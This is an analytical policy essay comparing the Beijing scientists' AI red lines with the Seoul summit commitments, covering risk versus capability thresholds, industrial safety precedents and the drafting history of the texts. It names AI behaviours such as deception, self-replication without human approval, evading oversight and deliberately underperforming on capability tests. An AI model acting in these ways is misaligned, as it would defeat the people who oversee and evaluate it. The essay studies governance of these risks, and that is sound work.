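In paragraph 1.2 of their statement at the AI Seoul Summit, the ministers recognised three jobs for governments: setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI, promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, and helping to identify thresholds. Paragraph W3 turned the last job into a plan, with the summit in France as the target date.

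The ministers' thresholds concern only the unprotected model. In both paragraphs, a threshold is the point at which the risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations. A threshold normally comes with an action to take when it is reached, but theirs did not. If the governments had agreed on a threshold and a new model had reached it, everyone would have known that the model needed mitigations, but the ministers had not settled how strong these should be, who would make the developer apply them, or what would happen if they failed.

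They did provide some of what is needed to decide on an action. Their criteria for assessing risk include a model's safeguards, how well they withstand attack, and how many people the model reaches, so an assessor following 1.2 could also estimate the residual risk. But the frameworks in 1.2 are only for "commercially or publicly available" models. They would not cover a model that a company uses internally and never releases, whereas the companies' own thresholds also apply during development.

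### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A month after the summit, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the fullest comparison of capability thresholds and risk thresholds. In their example of a risk threshold, an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger would describe the hacking skills at which the company must add safeguards, without specifying the likelihood of an attack.

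They prefer risk thresholds in principle, mainly because harm to society is what people care about. A harmless capability can cross a capability threshold, and a company can set its capability thresholds at very different levels of risk without noticing, for instance by being strict about hacking and lax about biology. Risk thresholds measure both dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalize the risk once it has an exciting new model.

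Nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as getting hold of a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

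They recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company should first define a risk threshold, then trace how the model could lead to harm and identify which capabilities would push the risk over that threshold. It should use those capabilities as its working thresholds. The risk threshold would inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the risk estimates improve.

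Choosing a baseline for measuring the risk is also difficult. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes. But if a company may assume that its competitors will release equally dangerous models, its own model adds almost no risk by this measure. Each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies do measure risk relative to competitors.

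The Beijing red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception look like capability thresholds. A company could copy the cyberattack line word for word into its safety framework, but there it would only mark the point at which the company must add stronger safeguards.

### Tolerable risk in industrial safety

Engineers and regulators argued about intolerable risk long before frontier AI existed. In 1986, after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from such plants was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

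In it, HSE distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. This gives three zones. Some risks are so great that the regulator must refuse them altogether, and others are so small that no further precaution is necessary. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

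HSE set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Members of the public had not chosen the risk, so HSE set their limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 from any single large plant, which was also the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear power stations, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

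These limits apply to the risk to one person, but the fear about AI is mostly of a single event that kills many. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) also sets a limit for accidents at major industrial sites. If an accident could kill 50 or more people, the risk is intolerable when its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable.

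Engineering doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it, and other regulators have chosen very different figures. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators of dangerous-goods transport treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while the Swiss environment office set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion.

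The Seoul commitments are structured much like HSE's top zone. HSE rules out an activity there, apart from exceptional cases, "unless the activity or practice can be modified" to reduce the risk, which is close to Seoul's "unless adequately mitigated". But HSE's ALARP requirement also applies below the limit, so a nuclear operator whose plant just meets the limit must keep making improvements until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The AI companies promised only to keep risks below their thresholds. HSE also set its limits itself, published them for comment and could refuse a licence. It wrote that the final judgement belonged to "the people who have to bear the risks", with experts as advisers.

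British safety law also contains prohibitions. Since 1967 it has banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because nobody found a way to control exposure that they trusted to work in practice. HSE calls such risks "intolerable" too. It also allows for a ban when experts are satisfied with the controls but the public is not. Bans are rare because most industrial hazards can be controlled. The framework remains in use, and in June 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing its principles. A regulator can therefore combine thresholds and prohibitions in one system, provided it can tell which hazards nobody can be trusted to control.

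### Who decides, and who has to prove what

| | Beijing red lines | Company Commitments | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line? | Scientists propose it; governments adopt aligned rules | Each company, with outside input | Governments, working with industry and others |
| Who judges a breach? | National regulators, by implication | The company | Nobody named |
| Who must prove what? | The developer, that its system will not cross a line | The company must satisfy itself that residual risk stays below its threshold | No burden of proof set |
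| Do mitigations count? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but with no required strength |
| What sanction follows? | The country loses market access if its rules fail the audit; none specified for the developer | None from outside; the company promises to stop | None |

At the ministers' session in Seoul, Brian Tse of Concordia AI described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". He was applying the companies' word, "intolerable", to the scientists' idea. A risk that the international community finds intolerable is presumably off limits to everybody, but under the Company Commitments each company decides for itself, so one company may be willing to take a risk that another finds intolerable.

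The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is with a new model. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Under the Beijing red lines, the developer has failed to show convincingly that the system is safe and should not go ahead. Under Commitment IV, the company may go ahead if it assesses that the residual risk would be below its threshold. Commitment IV does not specify how sure the company must be, so a cautious company and a careless one could make opposite decisions from the same inconclusive tests and both comply.

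The two approaches also call for different kinds of proof. Stelling and colleagues explain that a safety case for an AI system usually rests on one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. A company can use any of these to show that residual risk is low. On a strict reading, however, only the argument from inability satisfies the three Beijing lines that limit abilities, and it gets harder to make as models become more capable. A developer could meet the power-seeking line by showing that the model reliably does not try to gain power.

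The companies' text includes no sanctions, but governments have since begun to attach some. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Seoul drafters wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but that is difficult when a company defines its threshold with a word like "severe" and gives no measurable conditions.

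### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company decides that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack that would not have happened without its model must stay below 1 in 10,000.

Without safeguards, the model would create a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The company trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and closes suspicious accounts. Together these safeguards remove 95% of the risk, leaving 1 in 20,000. That is half the limit, so the company may release the model.

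This calculation assumes that the safeguards stay in place. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that somebody steals the weights and strips the safeguards off, which would bring back the full 1 in 1,000. In units of 1 in 10,000, the protected model contributes 0.5 and the stolen one 10:

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 10) = 0.45 + 1 = 1.45

The total is 1.45 in 10,000, so the model fails. Better filters alone would not be enough, because the stolen copy would still contribute 1 in 10,000 even if they stopped every attack through the company's own service. That risk meets the threshold, and the companies promised to act on risks that "meet or exceed" it. The company has to improve its security, and with the original filters it would need to cut the chance of theft to about 5%.

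The risk from theft also grows with time, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the chance of theft is 10% every year, there is a 19% chance that the weights will have been stolen by the end of the second year. The risk for that year is then about 2.3 in 10,000, treating each theft as if it happened at the start of the year. A company that publishes its weights has, in effect, a 100% chance of losing control of them, so its model carries a risk close to the full 1 in 1,000, unless the refusal training turns out to be very hard to remove.

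Even the original pass depended on an accurate risk estimate. If the true risk of the unprotected model were 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would reduce it to exactly 1 in 10,000, and the model would fail even without a theft. An error of that size is small for an estimate of this kind. For this reason, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting thresholds with a wide margin of safety and settling for "good, not perfect" ones rather than waiting for better data.

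The limit also covers only one model from one company. If each of the twenty signatories of the commitments released one model just under the limit, the combined chance of an attack would be about 1 in 500 a year. The commitments don't require the companies to add up their risks.

The Beijing line on weapons rules out any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design a weapon of mass destruction, however likely an attack is, so applying it to the same model takes no arithmetic. If the unprotected model would give substantial help, which is presumably why it is so dangerous, then whether the line is crossed depends on what counts as the "system".

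If the system is the trained model by itself, it crosses the line as soon as it exists, regardless of the filters or the quality of the company's security. Regulators should have prevented the company from building the model, even though it passed the company's own test before the test accounted for theft.

If the system is the whole product, including its safeguards, the company can argue that the product doesn't cross the line because it gives customers no substantial help. A stolen copy without safeguards would be a different system, and it would cross the line. Even on this reading, the company might not satisfy the scientists, who wanted developers to show convincingly that the lines "will not be crossed". A regulator who held the developer responsible for theft would be unlikely to accept a 10% chance of it.

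The wording of the Beijing statement supports both readings. The scientists wrote of "AI models" when they discussed registration and "AI systems" when they set the red lines, which suggests that a system is more than a model. But they also wanted to keep "developed or deployed systems" from breaching the lines, so a system can evidently breach one before any customer has used it. The organisers' summary in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though stricter than the statement, supports the same conclusion. The narrower reading, in which safeguards matter little, seems closer to what the scientists intended, but they didn't settle the question. The Seoul drafters avoided the problem by writing "model or system" throughout and stating that mitigations count.

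The two can also disagree in the opposite direction. A model that gives each of its hundred million users only slight help with biology might raise the yearly chance of an attack above 1 in 10,000, and the company would then have to hold it back under its own threshold. The model would not cross the Beijing line, because it would not have substantially increased anyone's ability to design a weapon.

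## Did the Seoul wording come from the Beijing statement?

Most of the Seoul wording did not come from the Beijing statement. The companies' promises about thresholds closely follow guidance that the British government published in October 2023, more than four months before the scientists met in Beijing. The ministers' term for AI systems that copy themselves came from the testing organisation now called METR, and much of their language about weapons came from arms-control law. Only the phrase "explicit human approval" could well have come from Beijing, and the evidence for that is weak.

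### What each explanation would leave behind

Both the Beijing scientists and the Seoul ministers mentioned biological weapons, but so did almost everyone who wrote about dangerous AI in early 2024. Better evidence that the Seoul drafters borrowed from the Beijing statement would be an unusual phrase or odd choice of examples found in both, or a drafter's public remark that the red lines had been useful. The statement would also need to have appeared before the Seoul texts were finished.

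If the Beijing and Seoul texts drew on a common source, their shared wording should appear in an earlier document. Each text would probably also include parts of that document that the other lacks, because two groups rarely borrow exactly the same things.

If the two groups drafted independently, reacting to the same research and news without relying on any particular text, they would name some of the same dangers but in different words and with different limits. Independent drafting is hard to distinguish from use of a common source in a small field where people read each other's work, so the useful test is whether a specific earlier document explains the specific wording.

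In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments", which are a useful comparison because they obviously copied the Seoul commitments. Their promoters presented them as a domestic initiative, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that both sets of commitments promise, in similar language, to test for severe threats, be open about what models can and can't do, and have internal structures to manage the risks.

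The two Seoul texts resemble each other in the same way. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit listed criteria for assessing risk, and the companies listed factors for defining thresholds. Both lists start with capabilities and go on to "implemented safeguards", "deployment contexts" and "other relevant risk factors", in that order. Somebody evidently copied one list from the other, or both from a shared draft, as one would expect, since the same two governments organised both texts. No passage that long in the Beijing statement matches either Seoul text.

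### The drafting dates

The organisers of the Beijing meeting publicised the red lines on 17 March 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) records that on 8 May the European Commission showed a working party of member states drafts of the ministers' statement and two other summit documents, the leaders' declaration and the statement of intent on safety science. The member states sent written comments, and the Commission submitted revised versions on 13 May.

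After that, there was little room for change. The Council's note allowed further adjustments that the countries at the summit needed to reach agreement, provided these did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". Other governments may have pushed for their own changes in the last week, but a new category of danger would have been difficult to add.

Anyone who wanted to bring the scientists' ideas into the ministers' statement therefore had about seven weeks before the first known draft, and about eight before the EU's governments had a nearly final one. That is enough time to copy a phrase, so the wording could have been borrowed. It can't have come from the summit itself, because the EU's governments had already had the text for nine days when the ministers met on 22 May. The ministers wrote that their statement was "based on the discussion" at that session, but this must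 be a diplomatic formality.

The schedule was also tight. The Commission told member states that it had learned only "at a late stage" that the organisers wanted governments to sign documents, so it combined two steps of the approval procedure. People who have to write quickly tend to reuse existing language, so independent drafting is a little less likely. But the tight schedule doesn't favour the Beijing statement over any other source.

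The versions of 13 May are Council documents 9867/24 ADD 1 to 3. Comparing them with the final statement would show whether they already contained the phrase "explicit human approval". It wouldn't show who had suggested it, since the British and Korean hosts presumably sent the drafts to the Commission after earlier rounds of writing.

The Council's note does not cover the Company Commitments, to which the EU was not a party. Neither the companies nor the host governments appear to have published a drafting history for them, so the evidence has to come from the text.

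### The source of the companies' text

On 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a menu of safety practices for frontier AI companies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine areas of practice, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". The government stressed that it was not recommending any particular combination. Most of the Company Commitments are there already:

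| British guidance, October 2023 | Company Commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing and before deploying a model, and keep monitoring | Assess risks across the life of a model, including before deployment (I) |
| Set "risk thresholds" in advance, in consultation with outsiders such as government authorities | Set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate (II) |
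| Make thresholds testable, so that different observers would agree on whether a model had met one | It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold (closing definitions) |
| Commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, then assess the residual risk | Explain how mitigations will keep risks within thresholds (III) and go on only if residual risk would stay below them (IV) |
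| Prepare to pause development or deployment if a threshold is reached without the agreed mitigations | Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (IV) |
| Set up internal accountability, along with external verification | Set up internal accountability (VI) and explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII) |

Most risk management goes through steps like these, so similar ideas in a similar order could be a coincidence. The definitions of "frontier AI" are too similar to be coincidental. The British guidance defines the term in 25 words, and the companies at the AI Seoul Summit repeated 24 of them in the same order, adding "or systems" after "models" and changing "today's" to "the" before "most advanced models".

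Another clue to the sources of the companies' text is the list of "current best practices" in its opening paragraphs, which the companies say they will follow. The British guidance attributes six of its nine areas to promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023: testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, sharing information, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, and researching AI's risks. All six appear in the companies' list, in the same order. The Seoul drafters probably used the July promises directly, the British summary of them, or both.

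The UK government had suggested that a company should tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deploying it. The companies replaced this with a general promise to share details with trusted actors "as appropriate".

The British officials also took the approach from others, describing their guidance as a collection of practices that companies were already using or researchers were discussing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of a company policy with thresholds to METR itself, earlier in 2023, and dates the first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to that September. The British heading "responsible capability scaling" closely resembles that policy's name. METR has an interest in claiming the credit, but the order of publication supports its account.

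OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which comes closest to the fourth of the companies' commitments. OpenAI scored the danger of each model as low, medium, high or critical. According to the passages METR quotes, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigations, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. A score after mitigations measures residual risk, which is also the test in the fourth commitment. OpenAI set a stricter limit for deployment than for development, whereas the Seoul text does not distinguish the two.

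Google DeepMind's first framework is weaker evidence, because the company published it in May 2024, the month of the summit. Its staff must have been writing it while the hosts were negotiating the commitments, so ideas could have passed in either direction. When METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that August, it found the same main parts in all three: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting.

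In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman write that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of those three companies. They also describe the companies' close ties to the British government. In May 2023, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. A year later, all three companies signed the commitments from the second summit, in Seoul. Anderljung had helped to develop the idea of regulating frontier AI, so this is the side of the story he knows best, but the matching texts support his account.

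The word "intolerable" is harder to trace. The British guidance uses "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but it also suggests that companies might accept a risk only once they have reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", the phrase from HSE's guidelines. A British official who knew those guidelines would have found "intolerable" an obvious word. This is a guess, but the Beijing statement is a less likely source because the scientists did not use the word.

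The Beijing statement is therefore not needed to explain the companies' text. The British guidance came out four days before the date of the scientists' first joint statement, from the meeting near Oxford. If either tradition had influenced the other by March 2024, the scientists may have been the ones influenced, as by then they wanted registration above "compute or capability thresholds".

### The source of the ministers' vocabulary

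The ministers' statement needs a separate test because, unlike the companies' text, it names specific dangers. Its basic terms, "frontier AI" and "severe risks", were in use by 2023, when Anderljung and others proposed regulating frontier models, meaning those with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" (quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The ministers wrote of capabilities "that could pose severe risks". The Beijing scientists used neither "frontier" nor "severe". They wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. The ministers did not use "catastrophic", "existential" or "AGI".

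In their wording on weapons, the ministers used the terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery", which appear in Resolution 1540. They cited the resolution in the same paragraph, which is strong evidence that the terms came from it.

The word "chemical" is a little more interesting because it might have come from the Beijing statement, which referred to both the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The summit's earlier official texts don't seem to have paired the two kinds of weapon. The governments at Bletchley had mentioned biotechnology but not chemistry. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who had read the interim scientific report they commissioned, said its section on the misuse of science covered only biology.

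But the Seoul wording has simpler explanations. Resolution 1540 lists chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and OpenAI's framework already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. A drafter who started from the Beijing line would also have had to remove its main term, "weapons of mass destruction", and leave out nuclear weapons. The weapons paragraph was probably written by people who knew arms-control law well enough not to need the scientists' help.

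The ministers' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) comes from ARC Evals, now METR, which introduced it in 2023 in its first public report on testing AI agents. In that report, Kinniment and colleagues argued that measuring ARA could inform decisions about security and monitoring.

The term could readily have entered official use through ARC Evals, which already had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, one of its researchers soon suggested a "more concrete threshold" for the capability. Testers therefore had both the term and the idea of attaching a threshold to it by the time the Seoul drafters started work.

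The ministers could not have taken the full term from Beijing, because the scientists had not used it. The scientists' heading was "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", which looks like the same term with "adaptation" replaced by a clearer word. They also wrote of a system making "copies of itself", much as ARC Evals had written of agents that "create copies of themselves". If the scientists were drawing on ARC Evals' work, then both the Beijing and Seoul texts derive from it, and the ministers stayed closer to the original wording. Few outsiders would know what "adaptation" means in this context, so its presence in a diplomatic statement suggests that the drafters copied the term whole.

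The ministers mentioned deception and replication in one sentence, and both are on the scientists' list, but a Chinese technical standard had already paired them. TC260, the main Chinese body for cybersecurity standards, issued it at the end of February 2024, shortly before the Beijing meeting. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements by experts and officials in the two countries, quotes the standard, which tells providers to be careful with models that are able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

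That Chinese standard is closer to the Beijing list than the Seoul statement is, because it also includes self-modification. The scientists, several of whom advise Chinese institutions, may have known about the standard. British and Korean officials are less likely to have known about it. The simplest explanation is that by early 2024 people in several countries saw deception and self-copying as the two main ways of losing control of an AI system.

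The structure also differs, since the ministers put deception under the evasion of human oversight, a heading the scientists did not use. A drafter could have rearranged the parts of the Beijing line this way, but the wording shows no sign of it, and independent drafting is enough to explain the passage.

### "Explicit human approval"

The closest match between the texts is the phrase "without explicit human approval", which the Beijing statement follows with "and assistance" and the Seoul ministers' statement with "or permission". Both texts apply this condition to the same danger.

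The condition about approval did not come from ARC Evals' work. ARC Evals defined its term by what a system can do by itself, which does not depend on whether anyone has approved its use. Someone added the condition later.

The last two words of the Seoul phrase also look odd, because "or permission" adds almost nothing to "approval". A drafter who wanted to keep the Beijing phrase without requiring human assistance could have replaced "assistance" with a harmless synonym for "approval", which would produce the phrase the ministers adopted. This is the best argument in the Seoul texts that wording was borrowed from Beijing.

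The argument that the Seoul wording came from the Beijing statement has some weaknesses. Diplomats often string near-synonyms together, and the ministers repeatedly wrote "design, development, deployment and use" where one or two of those words would have been enough. The drafters also needed some condition, because companies routinely copy models onto new servers, often with automated tools, and a statement without one might have classed ordinary cloud computing as a severe risk. "Human approval" is the obvious condition to choose. Only "explicit" is hard to predict, and lawyers use that word often.

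As a rough estimate, suppose that a drafter working from the Beijing statement would have kept these words half the time, and that a drafter who had never seen it would have written them one time in ten. The match then multiplies the odds of borrowing by five, which raises an initial 10% chance that the drafters used the Beijing statement (odds of 1 to 9) to about 36% (5 to 9). If one in four drafters who had never seen the statement would have written the phrase, the chance rises to only about 18%.

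Both figures are probably too high. Anyone who searches two documents on the same subject for matching phrases is likely to find one, and this one stands out partly because the rest of the search turned up so little. Borrowing remains possible, but if a drafter did work from the full Beijing statement, they apparently took only a subordinate clause and left out its lines on cyberattacks and power-seeking and its enforcement plan.

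### People with a foot in both processes

Several people could have told the governments meeting in Seoul about the Beijing red lines, and Yoshua Bengio was the best placed to do so. When he signed the Beijing statement, he was chairing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim edition the Seoul ministers welcomed in the closing paragraphs of their statement.

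The interim report came out only a few days before the summit, after the Commission had submitted its revised texts. Government advisers would have seen drafts earlier, so the report may still have influenced the ministers' choice of dangers. But this would not make the Beijing statement the source. Bengio and the report's other writers knew the research on deception and replication at first hand, and could have passed it on to officials without the Beijing meeting. Bengio helped with both the statement and the report, which makes him a common source for the two texts.

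Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, and his company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. He may well have found the commitments easier to accept because he had already endorsed the stronger red lines. But the commitments name none of the five dangers in the Beijing statement, so if he raised the red lines in the negotiations, they probably didn't shape the text.

Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed the Beijing statement, heads the centre that serves as Singapore's AI safety institute, and Singapore joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. No public evidence connects Lam with the drafting of the ministers' statement.

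The officials who heard the scientists' case in person were Chinese. China did not join the ministers' statement, so the scientists' main official audience was poorly placed to influence its wording.

No organiser of the dialogues and no official involved in the summit appears to have claimed that the red lines shaped either Seoul text. The organisers' silence is some evidence against a link, because they hold these meetings to influence governments and would have good reason to tell their supporters if they had influenced a sentence in a statement by 27 countries. The officials' silence is weaker evidence, because they have less reason to talk about where a phrase came from.

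### Tse's speech to the ministers

The red lines reached the summit in one documented way. The hosts invited ten academic and civil society organisations, including Concordia AI, and Tse spoke in the first part of the ministers' session on 22 May. He called for international agreement on red lines and offered three starting points: the Bletchley Declaration, the scientific report, and a "recent dialogue in Beijing" that had agreed on five red lines. He mentioned two of the five, deception and autonomous replication.

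The ministers' statement covers those two best, but Tse's speech could not have caused the overlap, because the EU's governments had received the revised text nine days earlier. He might have seen a draft and picked the examples most likely to win agreement, or he might have thought them the most striking.

His wording suggests that he did not think the statement already reflected the scientists' list. He told the ministers that the world "can draw inspiration from" the Beijing consensus, which would be an odd thing to say if he believed they had just used it. He also wanted more than they had agreed to. He proposed continuous testing in all the main centres of AI development, including China, to give early warning of a red line. Countries would also prepare shared responses for when a model crossed certain risk thresholds. For example, they could require human oversight until its developer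 had proved it safe.

Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group for the scientific report, so Concordia may have had a channel to governments before May. But Tse's comment that the report did not yet cover chemistry shows that the group had not adopted every idea its members or their colleagues favoured. The speech is better evidence of what the ministers knew, because it means the governments in the room had heard of the five red lines by 22 May at the latest.

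### Who gets the credit

The ministers acknowledged Bletchley, the scientific report and several treaties, but not IDAIS. In their declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders likewise referred to earlier official work, including the G7's international code of conduct for AI developers. The omission of IDAIS is weak evidence that the scientists were neglected, because governments normally cite agreements they have made and reports they have ordered. They would have had little reason to cite a statement by private individuals, even if an official had copied a phrase from it.

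Later writers have not consistently credited the Beijing statement. Jackson and colleagues dated work on AI red lines from the Seoul summit, then discussed company frameworks and a later public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, without mentioning IDAIS. The World Economic Forum article on red lines credits the Beijing scientists, but one of them, Stuart Russell, co-wrote it.

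## Did the move from prohibitions to thresholds weaken the scientists' demand?

The move weakened the scientists' demand, mainly because the thresholds were left to the companies. The scientists wanted governments to make the red lines binding. At Seoul, the companies made unenforceable promises, and the ministers only planned to work on limits of their own. Thresholds backed by law would have been much closer to what the scientists wanted, and they have since asked for some legally binding ones.

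### The case for dilution

The thresholds turned a ban into a condition, since a company whose model reaches one may carry on if it judges its safeguards adequate. A ban settles the matter before anyone has a financial stake in it, whereas the company now decides after it has paid to train the model and with competitors close behind. The people judging the safeguards work for the company that wants to sell the model, and under these pressures even honest people can make bad decisions.

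When each company sets its own thresholds, even a careful company is in a difficult position. If it stops while its competitors continue, it loses business and somebody else builds the dangerous model anyway. Under a shared ban, everyone would have to stop at the same point. IDAIS proposed the red lines as "an international coordination mechanism", but there is very little coordination when sixteen companies each set their own thresholds.

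The Seoul texts are not binding, and a weak promise can do more harm than no promise if it reduces the pressure on governments to act. A minister who doesn't want to legislate can point out that the companies have already made commitments. Readers of the Computer Weekly headline about countries setting "red lines" could reasonably have concluded that governments had dealt with the problem.

The texts also leave out two of the five dangers, power-seeking and cyberattacks. The omission of cyberattacks looks worse now than it did in 2024. The scientists wrote in the London statement of April 2026 that the potential for harm was "currently most acute in the cyber domain". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

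### The case for thresholds

Nobody can enforce a ban without knowing when someone has broken it. A regulator who tried to fine a developer whose system had "unduly" increased its own influence would first have to decide what that word meant, and the developer's lawyers would propose a different definition. A ban this vague may go unenforced, or it may let officials prohibit whatever they dislike.

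The scientists asked for methods to make their red lines testable. For the weapons line, the result would be a capability threshold. On this view, the companies at Seoul agreed to start on the next part of the scientists' project.

The companies also promised to stop if they could not bring a model's risks below the threshold. If no safeguard can contain a danger, that promise has the same result as a red line, provided the company is honest about its safeguards.

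A ban on an ability also rules out its good uses. A system that can break into a hospital's network by itself can probably also find the weak points for the hospital to repair. The Beijing line rules out such a system even if only the hospital would use it. In London, however, the scientists recommended that developers give "validated defenders" early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, so that the defenders can fix weaknesses before wider release. This recommendation assumes that somebody is allowed to build such models.

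Finally, whether the demand was diluted depends on what the Company Commitments are compared with. They are weak compared with the Beijing statement, but that statement bound nobody, and no leading Western developer had signed it. Three companies had policies with thresholds before Seoul, and afterwards sixteen had promised to publish one. This is a good reason to welcome the commitments, but it doesn't show that they gave the scientists what they had asked for, and the worry about reducing the pressure remains.

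### Do thresholds make the limits more precise?

The claim that thresholds can be measured and bans cannot is only partly right. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about the danger of AI taking over AI research and so speeding up its own development. The Beijing line on self-improvement addresses the same danger, and the interviewers asked some participants about that line directly.

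Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group as a whole was divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. They therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about the remedy.

Both supporters and opponents of red lines saw problems with them. One is that a line tracks the danger less closely as it becomes more precise. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. Suppose a regulator banned any model that could complete 80% of a fixed set of AI research tasks without help. Testers could check this easily, but a model might score below 80% and still design a better successor by some method that the tasks didn't cover. Another might reach 80% by doing routine coding very quickly, without being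 able to come up with a useful idea. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test.

The regulator could avoid all this by keeping the Beijing wording, but then it would be unclear what counted as self-improvement. One participant gave the example of compiler optimisation, the routine adjustment of software to make it run faster, which hardly anyone would want to ban.

Thresholds have this problem just as much. A company that sets its Seoul threshold as a test score is drawing the kind of concrete line the forecaster described. The study can't show that researchers prefer thresholds to prohibitions either, because its definition of a red line, a limit that triggers a big response, covers both.

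Timing is also a problem for both approaches, because a limit can take effect so early that it blocks harmless work or too late to be useful. A researcher at a frontier company objected specifically to near-term capability thresholds, because reaching one might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

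The study's best argument for prohibition came from a former frontier company researcher, who described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will be wrong in some cases, but it is hard to argue around. That matters a good deal if the alternative is a company's judgement of its own safeguards.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more outside knowledge of the models companies use internally. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The Seoul summit did not provide this transparency, because company reporting is voluntary and the ministers' frameworks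 leave out models used only internally.

The study is more useful for its arguments than as a poll, and Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. They invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, about one in seven, and they found ten of those 25 through personal networks and recommendations. They also used an AI model, Claude, to classify participants' positions from the transcripts.

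Raman and colleagues at Berkeley had tried to turn the companies' phrase about intolerable risk into usable thresholds. They explicitly avoided drawing red lines, but some of their advice would help people who want to draw them. They recommend that assessors distinguish a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one by comparing it with a suitable base case. The Beijing red line on weapons has no base case. If a regulator chose one, such as an amateur with internet access but no AI, testers could give the same task to people with and without the model and measure the difference. The regulator would still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

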